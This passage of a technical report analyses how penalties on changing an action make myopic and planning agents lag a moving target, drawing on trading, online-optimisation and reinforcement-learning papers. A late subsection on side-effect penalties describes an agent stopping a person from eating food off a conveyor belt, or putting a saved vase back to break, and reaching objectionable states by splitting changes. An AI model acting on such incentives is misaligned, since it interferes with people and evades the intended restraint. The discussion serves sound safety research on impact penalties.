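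| Agent | First move | Lag after five steps | Total tracking loss | Total penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 1.00 | 5.90 | 213 | 24 | 237 |
| Planning | 2.82 | 1.90 | 53 | 74 | 127 |
| Moving at once | 10.00 | 0 | 0 | 450 | 450 |

The planner's total penalty is three times the myopic agent's, but its tracking loss is a quarter as large. In the first step, the planner's penalty and tracking loss add up to 62, against 45 for the myopic agent. But the planner starts the second step with a gap of 7.2 degrees instead of 9, and its penalty and tracking loss over the remaining steps add up to 65, against 192 for the myopic agent.

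The myopic agent ignores that any gap it leaves carries over to the next step, where it causes more tracking loss or has to be closed at a further penalty. If the target stays put, a gap of $e$ at the end of a step adds a total of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(1-\delta)e^2$ to later tracking losses and penalties. The planner adds this total to the current tracking loss, so it behaves like a myopic agent whose tracking loss has curvature $m+\lambda(1-\delta)$, which is 3.54 in the example instead of 1.

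Its effective penalty ratio is therefore $9/3.54=2.54$. In general the effective ratio $r'$ satisfies $r'(1+r')=r$, which gives

$$r'=\frac{\sqrt{1+4r}-1}{2}.$$

All the myopic formulas for the lag also hold for a planner that expects the target to stay put, with $r'$ in place of $r$. For example, the half-life of the lag after a jump falls from 6.6 steps to 2.1.

The agent gets most of this benefit by planning only a few steps ahead. If it expects the target to stay put and minimises its total loss over the next two steps, it closes 17 per cent of the gap on its next move. Planning three steps ahead raises this to 22 per cent, and planning five steps ahead raises it to 27 per cent, close to the 28 per cent for an agent that plans infinitely far ahead.

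### Drift that the agent foresees

Suppose the target moves by $v$ at every step and the agent knows that this will continue. Once the agent has settled into moving by $v$ as well, the first-order condition becomes $-me+\lambda v-\beta\lambda v=0$, so

$$e=(1-\beta)\,r\,v.$$

To see why, imagine that the agent shifts its whole future path forward by a small amount $\varepsilon$. It makes one slightly larger move, which adds $\lambda v\varepsilon$ to the penalty once, and its later moves stay the same size. The shift reduces the tracking loss by $me\varepsilon$ at every step from then on, a discounted total of $me\varepsilon/(1-\beta)$. The agent keeps shifting forward until the two amounts are equal. If it doesn't discount the future, any lasting lag is worth removing.

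An agent that plans ahead removes the lag by aiming in front of the target. With $r=9$, $\beta=1$ and a drift of half a degree per step, it aims 1.27 degrees ahead of the target and trails that aim by the same amount, so it stays exactly on target.

If the agent discounts the future at all, some lag remains even when it knows exactly what the target will do. Economists noticed this lag because it looks like a mistake. Domowitz and Hakkio (1990), in *Interpreting an Error Correction Model*, studied how much money people choose to hold and derived a test of whether the best strategy never quite closes the gap to a growing target.

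The heavier the penalty, the more weight the agent has to give future losses to keep the lag small. At $\beta=0.99$, a loss 69 steps away counts half as much as one now, and the lag is $0.09v$ for $r=9$ but $10v$ for $r=999$.

### Drift that takes the agent by surprise

Now let the agent expect the target to stay put at every step, and let the target move by $v$ every time. The aim is then the target's current position. The agent smooths towards it with the fraction $\delta$ left open, so its lag settles at $v\,\delta/(1-\delta)$. With $\beta=1$ this is

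$$e=r'v=\frac{\sqrt{1+4r}-1}{2}\,v,$$

or $2.54v$ for $r=9$. The table gives both kinds of lag for $r=9$, in multiples of $v$.

| Discount factor $\beta$ | Lag if the agent foresees the drift | Lag if every move is a surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (myopic) | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.54 |

Patience alone removes about 70 per cent of a myopic agent's lag. The rest remains at any value of $\beta$ because the agent doesn't know where the target is going.

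An agent that repeatedly fails to predict the same drift is failing to learn, and a later section covers how it could estimate the drift. But if the target follows a random walk, the agent is right to expect it to stay where it is. The planner's rule is then the best possible one, and it still leaves some lag. With $r=9$ and random steps of half a degree, the planner's typical lag is 0.52 degrees, about half the myopic agent's 1.03. With $m=1$, its tracking loss and penalty together average 0.32 per step, compared with 0.59 for the myopic agent and 1.125 for an agent that follows the target exactly.

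### From linear to square-root growth

The difference between the myopic agent and the surprised planner widens as the penalty increases.

| Penalty ratio $r$ | Myopic: share of gap closed per step | Myopic lag | Surprised planner: share closed | Surprised planner's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $1v$ | 62% | $0.62v$ |
| 9 | 10% | $9v$ | 28% | $2.5v$ |
| 99 | 1% | $99v$ | 9.6% | $9.5v$ |
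| 999 | 0.1% | $999v$ | 3.1% | $31v$ |

A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose an agent spreads a move of size $J$ evenly over $n$ steps. Each step incurs a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(J/n)^2$, so the total penalty is proportional to $\lambda J^2/n$. The agent is off target for about $n$ steps, so the total tracking loss is proportional to $mJ^2n$. Their sum is smallest when $n^2$ is about $\lambda/m$, so the best duration is about $\sqrt r$ steps. The myopic agent weighs the penalty against only one step's tracking loss, so it takes about $r$ steps.

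Under surprise drift, quadrupling a large penalty roughly doubles the planner's lag and quadruples the myopic agent's. Planning reduces the lag most where the tracking loss is flattest. In the earlier two-direction example, the myopic agent's lag eventually reached 450 in the flat direction, where the penalty ratio is 900. A surprised planner would lag by about 15 in that direction.

Bank, Soner and Voß (2016), in *Hedging with Temporary Price Impact*, give the rule in continuous time, for almost any kind of moving target, including one that jumps. Their setting is a trader who wants to follow a given sequence of positions and faces a quadratic penalty on trading speed. With a tracking loss of curvature 1, a penalty weight $\kappa$ and an end date $T$, the best speed is

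$$\frac{1}{\sqrt\kappa}\tanh\!\left(\frac{T-t}{\sqrt\kappa}\right)(A_t-x_t),$$

where $A_t$ is again a weighted average of expected future targets. Far from the end date the $\tanh$ factor is nearly 1, and the weights in $A_t$ decay over a time of $\sqrt\kappa$. A surprised trader is then $\sqrt\kappa\,v$ behind a drifting target.

The control that Nutz and Voss call myopic also has this lag, and it moves as fast as an agent that plans ahead. An agent that is myopic in this report's sense has no useful counterpart in continuous time, because as the steps get shorter, the tracking loss it can avoid in one step shrinks to zero and it stops moving.

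The $\tanh$ factor falls to zero at the end date, so the trader slows down as that date approaches. Bank and colleagues explain that a late move isn't worth the penalty because it keeps the trader near the target for much less time than an early one. When the remaining time equals $\sqrt\kappa$, the trader closes a given gap at 76 per cent of full speed, and when half that time remains, at 46 per cent.

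Their formula for the lowest achievable cost also separates unexpected movement from foreseeable movement. The first part depends on the starting gap between action and aim, the second on how far the target is from the aim over time, and the third on how much the aim fluctuates as new information arrives. The third part is zero for a drift that the trader foresees, but it is the only part that keeps growing for a random walk far from the end date.

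### Aiming at a target that will come back

So far, planning has made the agent faster. When the agent expects the target to return, planning makes it hold back. Suppose the target tends towards zero, losing a fraction $\varphi$ of its value per step on average. With $\beta=1$, the aim is then

$$A_t=\frac{\theta_t}{1+\varphi r'},$$

so the agent largely ignores a displacement that will soon disappear and follows one that will last.

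Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen (2013), in *Dynamic Trading with Predictable Returns and Transaction Costs*, derive this for an investor whose target is the portfolio that would be best if trading were free. They summarise the strategy as aiming in front of the target and trading partway towards the aim, and compare the investor to a hunter who aims ahead of a flying duck.

They tested it on 15 commodity futures between 1996 and early 2009, predicting returns from price changes over the past five days, year and five years. The five-day signal loses half its strength in 2.4 days, the one-year signal in 206 days and the five-year signal in 700 days. Their parameters amount to a penalty ratio of 500. A myopic investor would close 0.2 per cent of the gap per day, while the planner closes about 4.4 per cent by their formula. The planner's aim includes about 15 per cent of the position implied by the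 five-day signal, 93 per cent of that implied by the one-year signal and 98 per cent of that implied by the five-year signal.

The test measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is return relative to risk. Following the target exactly gave a ratio of 0.83 before trading costs and −9.84 after. The planner's ratio was 0.62 before costs and 0.58 after. The test also included ten strategies that traded directly towards the current target, each at a different fixed speed. After costs, the planner's ratio was about 20 per cent higher than the best of these strategies achieved.

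This last comparison matters because a myopic agent's speed is easy to correct. A designer can lower the penalty weight until the effective ratio is right, which is enough for a random-walk target. But Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen point out that no choice of weights corrects the aim when parts of the target fade at different rates. At high speed the investor wastes money chasing the five-day signal, and at low speed it misses much of the gain from the other signals. They estimated the signals on the same data they used for the test, so the strategies' ratios are probably all too high. The comparison between strategies is more informative, since all of them used the same predictions.

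Shi (2025), in *Dynamic Portfolio Choice with Intertemporal Hedging and Transaction Costs*, finds that the structure also holds when investors maximise utility. They still trade at a constant speed towards a target adjusted for the risk of holding assets that are expensive to sell.

### Seeing a few steps ahead

Many agents know the target exactly for only a short time ahead. A robot may have the next second of its path already planned, and a power company can forecast the next hour's demand quite well.

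For a jump, the value of such a preview has a simple form. With $m=1$, $r=9$, $\beta=1$ and $n$ steps' notice of a 10-degree jump, the planner's total cost is

$$74.0+53.1\,\delta^{2n}.$$

Without notice of the jump, the agent's loss is 127, as found above. One step of notice reduces it to 101, two to 88 and five to 76. Even with unlimited notice the loss is 74, because the agent still has to move 10 degrees and is off target while it does so. In that case the agent starts moving early, and is at 4.2 degrees just before the jump and 5.8 just after. Each extra step of notice removes nearly half of the remaining loss above 74.

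Li, Qu and Li (2018), in *Online Optimization with Predictions and Switching Costs*, prove a similar result for general target paths. They measure an algorithm by its regret, which is its total cost minus that of the best sequence of actions in hindsight. They assume the agent sees the next $W$ cost functions exactly, counting the current one. They show that, with a quadratic tracking loss, every deterministic algorithm has some target path on which its regret is at least a constant times $\delta^{2W}$ times the total distance the target travels, provided this distance is large enough.

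Their proof uses a target that jumps at intervals to one of two positions, chosen by a coin flip. The best path in hindsight begins to respond before each jump, giving the target $k$ steps ahead a weight that falls no faster than $\delta^k$. An agent can't know the outcome of a flip beyond its window, however much it computes, so it misses this part of the response.

The preview the agent needs therefore grows with the square root of the penalty $r$. To remove 99 per cent of the avoidable cost of a jump, it needs about 7 steps for $r=9$, 23 for $r=99$ and 73 for $r=999$, or roughly $2.3\sqrt r$. A preview much shorter than $\sqrt r$ steps helps little.

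Li and colleagues also propose two algorithms that avoid solving the full planning problem at each step. Both make a rough guess at each action $W$ steps in advance and improve it once per step until the action is due, one by ordinary gradient descent and the other by an accelerated version. For $r=9$, reducing the guaranteed regret by a factor of 100 takes about 168 more steps of preview with the ordinary version and 26 with the accelerated one. This extra preview grows in proportion to $r$ for the ordinary version and to $\sqrt r$ for the accelerated one.

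These figures are worst-case guarantees, and the algorithms may do better in practice. Li and colleagues simulated the algorithms on five days of real electricity demand and wind data and compared them with model predictive control, which plans over the whole visible window at every step but carries out only the first action. The accelerated algorithm needed a window almost twice as long as model predictive control did to reach the same regret, but it ran about 70 times faster with a window of five steps.

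### When the predictions are wrong

Li and colleagues assume exact predictions, which they admit may be unrealistic. In the quadratic model with $r=9$, an agent that is certain the target will jump by 10 degrees at the next step moves 2.0 degrees early. Compared with having no notice, this lowers the total loss by 25.7 if the jump happens. If the prediction is a false alarm, it raises the total loss by the same amount by the time the agent has returned to its old position.

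Because the two amounts are equal, acting on the alarm as if it were certain lowers the expected cost only if such alarms are right more than half the time. Acting on the expected target, as the planning rule prescribes, is better. If the jump has probability $p$, the agent moves $2.0p$ degrees early and lowers its expected cost by $25.7p^2$. A prediction therefore never raises the expected cost if the agent assigns it the right probability.

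Errors about drift have a similar symmetry. If the agent believes the target drifts by $u$ per step when it really drifts by $v$, its lag with $\beta=1$ settles at

$$e=r'(v-u).$$

If an agent with $r=9$ misjudges the drift by half a degree per step, it ends up 1.27 degrees ahead of the target if the estimate is too high, or behind if it is too low. Any estimate between zero and twice the true drift is better than assuming no drift. Even if the agent gets the speed right but the direction wrong, it lags by $5.1v$, less than the myopic agent's $9v$, because it still closes the gap faster.

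How far ahead an agent should plan depends on how its prediction errors are related. *Online Convex Optimization Using Predictions* (Chen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015) studies this for an algorithm called Averaging Fixed Horizon Control, with a penalty on the absolute size of each change. If errors at different steps are independent, the algorithm does best by looking as far ahead as it can, even when the errors are large. If errors at neighbouring steps are strongly correlated, it does best by looking a fixed number of steps ahead, even when the errors are small. This is probably because independent errors partly cancel when a plan draws on many predictions, whereas a run of errors in the same direction shifts the whole plan. Real forecasts often have such runs because, as the paper notes, one overestimate is likely to follow another.

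## What changes if the penalty is not a squared distance from the last action?

The myopic agent's lag under drift, $rv$, is proportional to the target's speed only because the penalty is quadratic. If the penalty is proportional to the size of the change, the agent trails by the same distance at every speed. If engineers instead cap the size of each change, the agent keeps up exactly with a target that moves less than the cap at each step, but falls further and further behind a faster one. If the penalty measures change from a fixed starting point rather than from the last action, the agent never closes the gap.

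### Other powers of the change

Let the penalty be $\frac{\lambda}{p}|x-x_{t-1}|^p$, so that $p=2$ is the basic model. For any $p$ above 1 the agent still stops where the slopes of the tracking loss and the penalty balance:

$$m\,|\theta_t-x_t|=\lambda\,|x_t-x_{t-1}|^{p-1}.$$

In steady drift the action moves by $v$ at every step, which gives

$$e=r\,v^{p-1}.$$

At $p=1$ the formula gives a lag of $r$ at any speed. This is correct, although the penalty then has a corner at zero and needs separate treatment. The table uses $r=9$ throughout. Its last column shows how long the agent takes to come within 0.1 degrees of a target that has jumped by 10 degrees.

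| Penalty | Lag at $v=0.1$ | $v=0.5$ | $v=1$ | $v=2$ | Steps after a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value ($p=1$) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | never arrives |
| $p=1.5$ | 2.8 | 6.4 | 9 | 12.7 | about 800 |
| Quadratic ($p=2$) | 0.9 | 4.5 | 9 | 18 | 44 |
| Cubic ($p=3$) | 0.09 | 2.25 | 9 | 36 | 19 |
| No penalty, cap of 1 degree per step | 0 | 0 | 0 | grows by 1 per step | 10 |

All five agents make the same first move of 1 degree after the jump and differ only in how they finish. Close to the target the remaining moves are small. A cubic penalty is very low for small moves, so the agent makes them quickly, while with $p=1.5$ the penalty for small moves is relatively high and the agent approaches the target slowly.

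High powers therefore suit a target that usually moves slowly but occasionally jumps, if the designer wants the agent to follow the slow movement and resist the jumps. Low powers make the agent resist the slow movement and follow the jumps. The rows agree at 1 degree per step only because 1 raised to any power is 1. The ratio $r$ has no units when $p=2$, but it has units for other powers, so an engineer who switches from degrees to radians then has to rescale it.

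The power $p$ also determines whether the penalty discourages sudden changes. Covering a distance $J$ in $n$ equal steps incurs a total penalty of $\lambda J^p n^{1-p}/p$. With a quadratic penalty ($p=2$), this total shrinks as the number of steps grows. With an absolute-value penalty ($p=1$), it is the same for any $n$, so the penalty discourages movement without favouring gradual movement over a single jump.

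### The dead zone

For $p=1$, the penalty rises at the rate $\lambda$ however small the movement. Moving towards the target lowers the tracking loss at the rate $m$ times the gap. The myopic agent therefore stays still while the gap is at most $r$ (its dead zone), and otherwise moves just far enough to leave a gap of $r$.

If the target starts to drift by 0.5 degrees per step, an agent with $r=9$ doesn't move for 18 steps, then follows 9 degrees behind. If the target then reverses at the same speed, the agent stays still until the target is 9 degrees away on the other side, which takes 36 steps. Worn gears have a similar delay, because a driving wheel that reverses has to turn through the slack before it moves the other wheel.

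The dead zone suppresses small movements of the target, whereas the quadratic penalty suppresses fast ones. A target that swings by 8 degrees either way doesn't move the agent at all, however slowly it swings. A target that flips between +20 and −20 degrees at every step makes the agent flip between +11 and −11, while the quadratic penalty would reduce the swing to about 5 per cent of its size. An absolute-value penalty therefore protects well against small sensor errors but poorly against large ones.

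Much of this gap arises because the agent considers only the current step. If the target stays put, a planner with discount factor $\beta$ leaves a gap of only $(1-\beta)r$, which at $\beta=0.99$ is 0.09 degrees instead of 9. If the target drifts and the planner foresees it, the same factor applies for every power $p$, and the lag is $(1-\beta)\,r\,v^{p-1}$.

### Caps on the step size

As $p$ grows without limit, the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{p}|\Delta x/c|^p$ becomes a cap $c$ on the size of each change. Changes smaller than $c$ carry no penalty, and larger ones become impossible. The agent does not lag behind a target whose speed $v$ is below $c$. If $v$ exceeds $c$, the lag grows by $v-c$ at every step, and no choice of weights helps because the agent is already moving as fast as it can.

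Under a cap, the agent keeps falling behind for as long as a burst lasts. Suppose the target moves by 2 degrees per step for 20 steps and then stops. With a cap of 1 degree per step, the agent is 20 degrees behind when the target stops and catches up 20 steps later. With a quadratic penalty and $r=9$, it is 15.8 degrees behind, because it speeds up as the gap widens, but it then takes 49 steps to come within 0.1 degrees. A cap also lets the designer limit how far the machine moves in one step, while a quadratic penalty allows a move of any size if the gap is large enough.

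### Targets that wander

A random-walk target keeps changing direction, so the agent has to decide which movements are worth following. We can roughly estimate how a planner's lag grows with the penalty by balancing the tracking loss against the penalty.

Suppose the agent tolerates errors of about $\delta$. A random walk with step variance $s^2$ takes about $h=(\delta/s)^2$ steps to wander that far, since its typical distance grows with the square root of time. The agent then has to correct by about $\delta$ once every $h$ steps. The tracking loss per step is about $m\delta^2$, and the penalty per step depends on its form:

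| Penalty | Average penalty per step | Balanced lag | Effect on lag of doubling the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, correction spread over $h$ steps | $\lambda(\delta/h)^2=\lambda s^4/\delta^2$ | $s\,r^{1/4}$ | +19% |
| Absolute value | $\lambda\delta/h=\lambda s^2/\delta$ | $(s^2r)^{1/3}$ | +26% |
| Fixed charge $K$ per move | $K/h=Ks^2/\delta^2$ | $(s^2K/m)^{1/4}$ | +19% |

*Asymptotic Lower Bounds for Optimal Tracking* (Cai, Rosenbaum and Tankov, 2015) makes this argument rigorous in continuous time. It proves lower bounds on the total loss of any strategy as the penalty becomes small, with the scaling in the table. The target may drift, and its variability may change over time. The drift does not affect the leading term because random movement carries the target much further than drift does between two closely spaced corrections.

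They also solve the one-dimensional cases explicitly. With a quadratic penalty, the agent again moves at a speed proportional to the gap. With an absolute-value penalty, it stays still while the gap is within a dead zone, and at the edge it moves just enough to stay inside. With a fixed penalty for each change, it waits until the gap reaches a threshold and then jumps all the way to the target, as Caballero and Engel's firms do. If the penalty also has a part proportional to the size of the change, the agent jumps only part of the way back.

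In the notation used here, the best dead zone reaches

$$U=\left(\tfrac32\,r\,s^2\right)^{1/3}$$

on either side. For $r=9$ and $s=0.5$ that is 1.5 degrees, against the myopic agent's 9. If the target moves half a degree up or down at random, with $m=1$, the narrower zone leaves a typical lag of 1.0 degree and a total cost of 1.14 per step. The myopic agent is typically 5.3 degrees off, at a total cost of 14.4. An agent that ignored the penalty and followed every movement would incur only 4.5, so here myopia is about three times worse than having no restraint at all.

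If each change of action incurs a fixed penalty $K$, the best threshold for moving is a gap of $(12s^2K/m)^{1/4}$ between the action and the target, which is 2.3 degrees for $K=9$. A myopic agent would wait until the gap reached 4.2 degrees, where the current step's tracking loss alone exceeds the penalty.

These rules are simple enough to use for targets more complicated than a random walk. In *Asymptotic Optimal Tracking*, Cai, Rosenbaum and Tankov (2016) study strategies that depend only on the present gap and keep it inside a zone whose size may change over time. In many cases, including the one-dimensional case with fixed and proportional penalties, such strategies reach the lower bounds as the penalty becomes small.

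### Rougher and smoother wandering

Many real paths wander but are not random walks. Autran (2026), in *Singular Tracking of Fractional Brownian Motion Under Proportional Costs*, studies targets whose typical movement over a time $h$ grows as $h^H$, with $H$ between 0 and 1. At $H=\tfrac12$ the target follows the continuous version of a random walk. A movement in one direction tends to continue when $H>\tfrac12$ and to reverse when $H<\tfrac12$, which makes the path look more jagged.

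The balance works as before with a different waiting time. Leaving out constants, the target takes $h=\delta^{1/H}$ to wander a distance $\delta$, so an absolute-value penalty accrues at the rate $\lambda\delta/h=\lambda\delta^{1-1/H}$. Setting this equal to the tracking loss, which is of order $\delta^2$, gives

$$\delta\sim\lambda^{H/(1+H)}.$$

The sum of the tracking loss and the penalty grows as the square of this. Autran proves that rate for small penalties and finds how the sum divides between the two in any nearly optimal strategy.

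| $H$ | Growth of the lag | Effect on lag of doubling the penalty | Tracking loss as a share of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (jagged) | $\lambda^{0.20}$ | +15% | 60% |
| 0.5 (random walk) | $\lambda^{0.33}$ | +26% | 33% |
| 0.75 (persistent) | $\lambda^{0.43}$ | +35% | 14% |

When the target is jagged, most of its movements soon reverse, so the agent does best not to react to them and to accept the error. The movements of a persistent target add up, so the agent has to follow it, and most of the total loss comes from the penalty.

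Autran shows that even an agent that sees the whole future has a cost with the same exponent, so foresight can lower the cost only by a constant factor. Knowing the target's entire past doesn't change the leading term. The result applies only to penalties proportional to the size of the change. The next section covers quadratic penalties on irregular paths.

### Measuring change in the objective's own units

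When an agent sets several numbers at once, the ordinary quadratic penalty gives a lag of $\lambda H^{-1}v$, which is largest in the directions where the objective is flattest. (Here $H$ is the curvature matrix again.) A designer can remove this unevenness by weighting changes with the same curvature as errors, using the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta x^{\top}H\,\Delta x$, where $\Delta x=x-x_{t-1}$. The condition for the minimum is then

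$$H(\theta_t-x_t)=\lambda H(x_t-x_{t-1}),$$

and $H$ cancels. The lag under steady drift is $e=\lambda v$ in every direction, with $\lambda$ now a pure number that takes the place of $r$.

In the earlier example with curvatures of 1 and 0.01, the eventual lags were 4.5 and 450. With the weighted penalty and $\lambda=9$, both are 4.5. In the two-joint arm, joint 1, whose target drifts by 0.01 degrees per step, trails by 0.09 degrees, and joint 2 stays on its motionless target instead of ending up 4.5 degrees past it. The hand is still 0.09 degrees off, as before.

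The weighted penalty smooths less in the flat direction. If the target there flips back and forth at every step, about 5 per cent of the movement gets through, compared with 0.06 per cent under the ordinary penalty. Whether this matters depends on why the designer wanted a penalty. Motors wear out according to how much they move, even when the movement hardly affects the task, so the ordinary penalty may be the right one for limiting wear, despite its uneven lag. The weighted penalty also requires the designer to know $H$, which is often the hard part for a learned controller.

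### When the action is a set of probabilities

Many agents trained by reinforcement learning don't choose a number. They have a policy $\pi$, which gives each available action $a$ a probability $\pi(a)$. The usual way to penalise a change of policy is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{t-1})=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{t-1}(a)}.$$

The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is the average log-ratio of new to old action probabilities, weighted by the new ones. It is zero when the policies are identical and positive otherwise. Going from even odds on two actions to 90:10 gives a divergence of 0.37 nats.

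Let $Q_t(a)$ be the agent's current estimate of the long-run reward for choosing $a$. Training methods often add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities, with a weight $\tau$. The agent then maximises

$$\sum_a\pi(a)Q_t(a)-\tau\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{t-1}).$$

The probabilities have to add up to 1, so at the maximum the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ must equal the same constant:

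$$Q_t(a)-\tau\log\pi(a)-\lambda\big[\log\pi(a)-\log\pi_{t-1}(a)\big]=\text{constant}.$$

Solving for $\log\pi(a)$ gives the update rule,

$$\log\pi_t(a)=\frac{Q_t(a)+\lambda\log\pi_{t-1}(a)}{\lambda+\tau}+\text{constant}.$$

Without the KL penalty the agent would choose the policy $\pi_t^*$ with $\log\pi_t^*=Q_t/\tau$ up to a constant. That policy is the target, and the rule becomes

$$\log\pi_t=\alpha\log\pi_t^*+(1-\alpha)\log\pi_{t-1}+\text{constant},\qquad\alpha=\frac{\tau}{\lambda+\tau}.$$

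This is exponential smoothing of log-probabilities with penalty ratio $r=\lambda/\tau$. The match is exact because the reward and the entropy bonus together equal $-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t^*)$ plus a constant. As with the curvature-weighted penalty, the agent measures its error and its change in the same units, so all actions' log-odds lag equally.

**Without an entropy bonus** ($\tau=0$), old estimates keep their full weight. Each update adds $Q_t/\lambda$ to the old log-probabilities, so the policy reflects the sum of all past estimates. An agent that has preferred one action for a long time then needs a long time to switch to another.

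Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and $\lambda=9$. A is better by 2 for 100 steps, after which B is better by 2. With $\tau=1$, the log-odds in favour of A level off at 2, which is a probability of 88 per cent, and the agent prefers B within 7 steps of the reversal. With $\tau=0$, the log-odds rise by 0.22 at every step and reach 22. They then fall at the same rate, so the agent needs 100 steps to return to even odds. After 90 of those steps, it still chooses A about 90 per cent of the time.

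This can be worth accepting because the estimates $Q_t$ contain errors, and summing or averaging many of them cancels some of the error. In *Leverage the Average*, Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020) showed that KL regularisation implicitly averages the successive estimates. From this they derived a performance bound that grows linearly with the planning horizon, instead of the usual quadratic growth.

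*StaQ* (Davey, Shilova and colleagues, 2025) analyses the version with both a KL penalty and an entropy bonus. Two earlier analyses of this type of policy update had implied that estimation errors do the least harm with no KL penalty, which contradicted the averaging result. The paper shows that the averaging effect holds even when the penalty applies only to the policy update and not to the estimation of $Q$.

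The bound also shows how much the averaging slows convergence. The agent keeps a fraction $q=\lambda/(\lambda+\tau)$ of the old log-probabilities at each update. The slowest-shrinking term in the bound shrinks by a factor of about $q$ per update when $q$ is above the discount factor, and by about the discount factor when $q$ is below it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a KL penalty therefore slows the guaranteed convergence noticeably only when $r$ exceeds 99. This applies to a fixed task, where the target moves only because the agent's own estimates improve. In a changing environment, a smaller $r$ can also cause a noticeable lag.

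A limited memory also bounds the delay. Davey and colleagues keep only the last $M$ estimates of $Q$. On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, performance improved with a longer memory up to a point, after which it was close to performance with unlimited memory. They also mention an earlier method that used $\tau=0$ but saved only the last ten estimates. In the two-action example, an equal-weight sum of ten estimates would return to even odds five steps after the reversal.

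Practical algorithms may lag further than the formula implies, because a neural network usually can't reach the policy that the rule prescribes in one update. *An analysis of Mirror-Descent Soft Actor-Critic* (2026) examines a method that takes a single gradient step towards the KL-penalised target for each new estimate of $Q$. The network then lags behind that target, which itself lags. If both stages act like exponential smoothing, their lags add under steady drift.

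### A fixed starting point

So far the agent has paid for moving away from its last action. Suppose it pays instead for its distance from a fixed anchor $x_0$, so that the penalty is $\frac{\lambda}{2}(x-x_0)^2$. The same algebra as in the basic model gives $x_t=\alpha\theta_t+(1-\alpha)x_0$, and the error is

$$\theta_t-x_t=(1-\alpha)(\theta_t-x_0).$$

With a fixed anchor and $r=9$, the agent covers only a tenth of the distance from the anchor to the target. If the target jumps 10 degrees from the anchor, the agent stays 9 degrees short of it. If the target instead drifts away from the anchor at 0.5 degrees per step, the error after 100 steps is 45 degrees and still growing, whereas an agent with a moving anchor would be 4.5 degrees behind.

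The agent makes its full response in the same step, and its action doesn't depend on earlier targets, so this error is not a lag. A fixed anchor shrinks the agent's response to fast and slow swings of the target by the same factor, so it doesn't filter out jitter in particular. Planning ahead makes no difference, because today's action doesn't affect tomorrow's penalty.

Fixed anchors are common in reinforcement learning. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an agent that maximises its reward minus a KL penalty towards a known reference policy. With penalty weight $\lambda$, the best policy's log-odds differ from the reference's by the difference in reward divided by $\lambda$, which is 0.22 in the two-action example. The moving anchor with $\tau=0$ follows the same formula at each step, but its reference is the previous policy, so the shifts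 add up to 22 after 100 steps.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes the pull of such an anchor in a model of training with unreliable rewards, where the policy divides its probability between good and bad options. A KL penalty on that division pulls the log-odds back towards the reference in proportion to their distance from it. A penalty on successive changes slows the policy down but doesn't pull it back towards the reference.

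Designers can also combine the two by fixing the anchor for $N$ steps and then resetting it to the current action. As resets become rarer, the penalty behaves less like friction and more like a spring. Under steady drift, the lag just before each reset settles at $rNv$. With $r=9$, $N=10$ and $v=0.5$, this is 45 degrees, ten times the lag with a reset at every step.

### Baselines for penalties on side effects

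AI safety researchers face the same choice of anchor when they penalise an agent for its impact on its surroundings, such as when a household robot breaks a vase. Krakovna and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, compare three baselines: the state of the world at the start, the state it would have reached if the agent had never acted, and the state that would follow if the agent stopped acting now, which they call the stepwise baseline.

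These penalties measure impact by what the agent can still reach or achieve, which involves much more than a distance along a line, but the one-variable model still shows how the baselines differ. Let $x$ be the state of the world, which drifts by $w$ per step if left alone. The agent's target drifts by $v$ per step, and both start at $x_0$.

| Baseline | Anchor at step $t$ | Error | With $r=9$, $v=0.5$, $w=0.2$, $t=100$ |
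|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | $x_0$ | $(1-\alpha)vt$ | 45 |
| The agent never acts | $x_0+wt$ | $(1-\alpha)(v-w)t$ | 27 |
| Stepwise | $x_{t-1}+w$ | settles at $r(v-w)$ | 2.7 |

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalised even for changes it didn't cause, which gives it a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that stops a person from eating food off a conveyor belt. Using a world in which the agent never acted as the baseline removes this incentive but creates one to undo the agent's own effects. An agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a belt may afterwards put it back on, because the vase breaks in the world where the agent never acted. In the model, the anchor keeps pulling the agent towards that world, however long ago the agent changed things.

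The stepwise baseline removes that pull because it includes whatever the agent has already done. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) also uses this baseline. Its penalty is how much each action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing at that step.

In the model, a stepwise penalty limits how fast the agent changes the world but not how far. If the target is a state that people would object to, the agent still reaches it, only later. A quadratic penalty makes this worse because the agent can reduce the total penalty for a large change by splitting it into many small ones. Under an absolute-value penalty, the form that Turner and colleagues use for each of the other goals, splitting a change doesn't reduce the total penalty, at least along a single line. Only a penalty measured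 from a fixed anchor, or from one that ignores the agent's past actions, continues to restrain the total change, and it also keeps the agent from fully reaching harmless targets.

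## What can be guaranteed when the target's path is irregular or unknown?

With $r=9$, the myopic agent's total cost is ten times that of exact following when the target drifts steadily, but only about half that of exact following when the target follows a random walk. A designer who doesn't know how the target will move therefore can't judge a penalty weight from either figure alone. Some guarantees need only a rough measure of how far the target tends to move in a short time. Others hold for any path and compare the agent's cost with the lowest cost achievable if the whole path had been known in advance.

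### Bounds from the target's roughness

Nutz and Voss work in continuous time, where the total cost over a period $T$ is

$$E\int_0^T\left[\tfrac12(x_t-\theta_t)^2+\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\,\dot x_t^2\right]dt .$$

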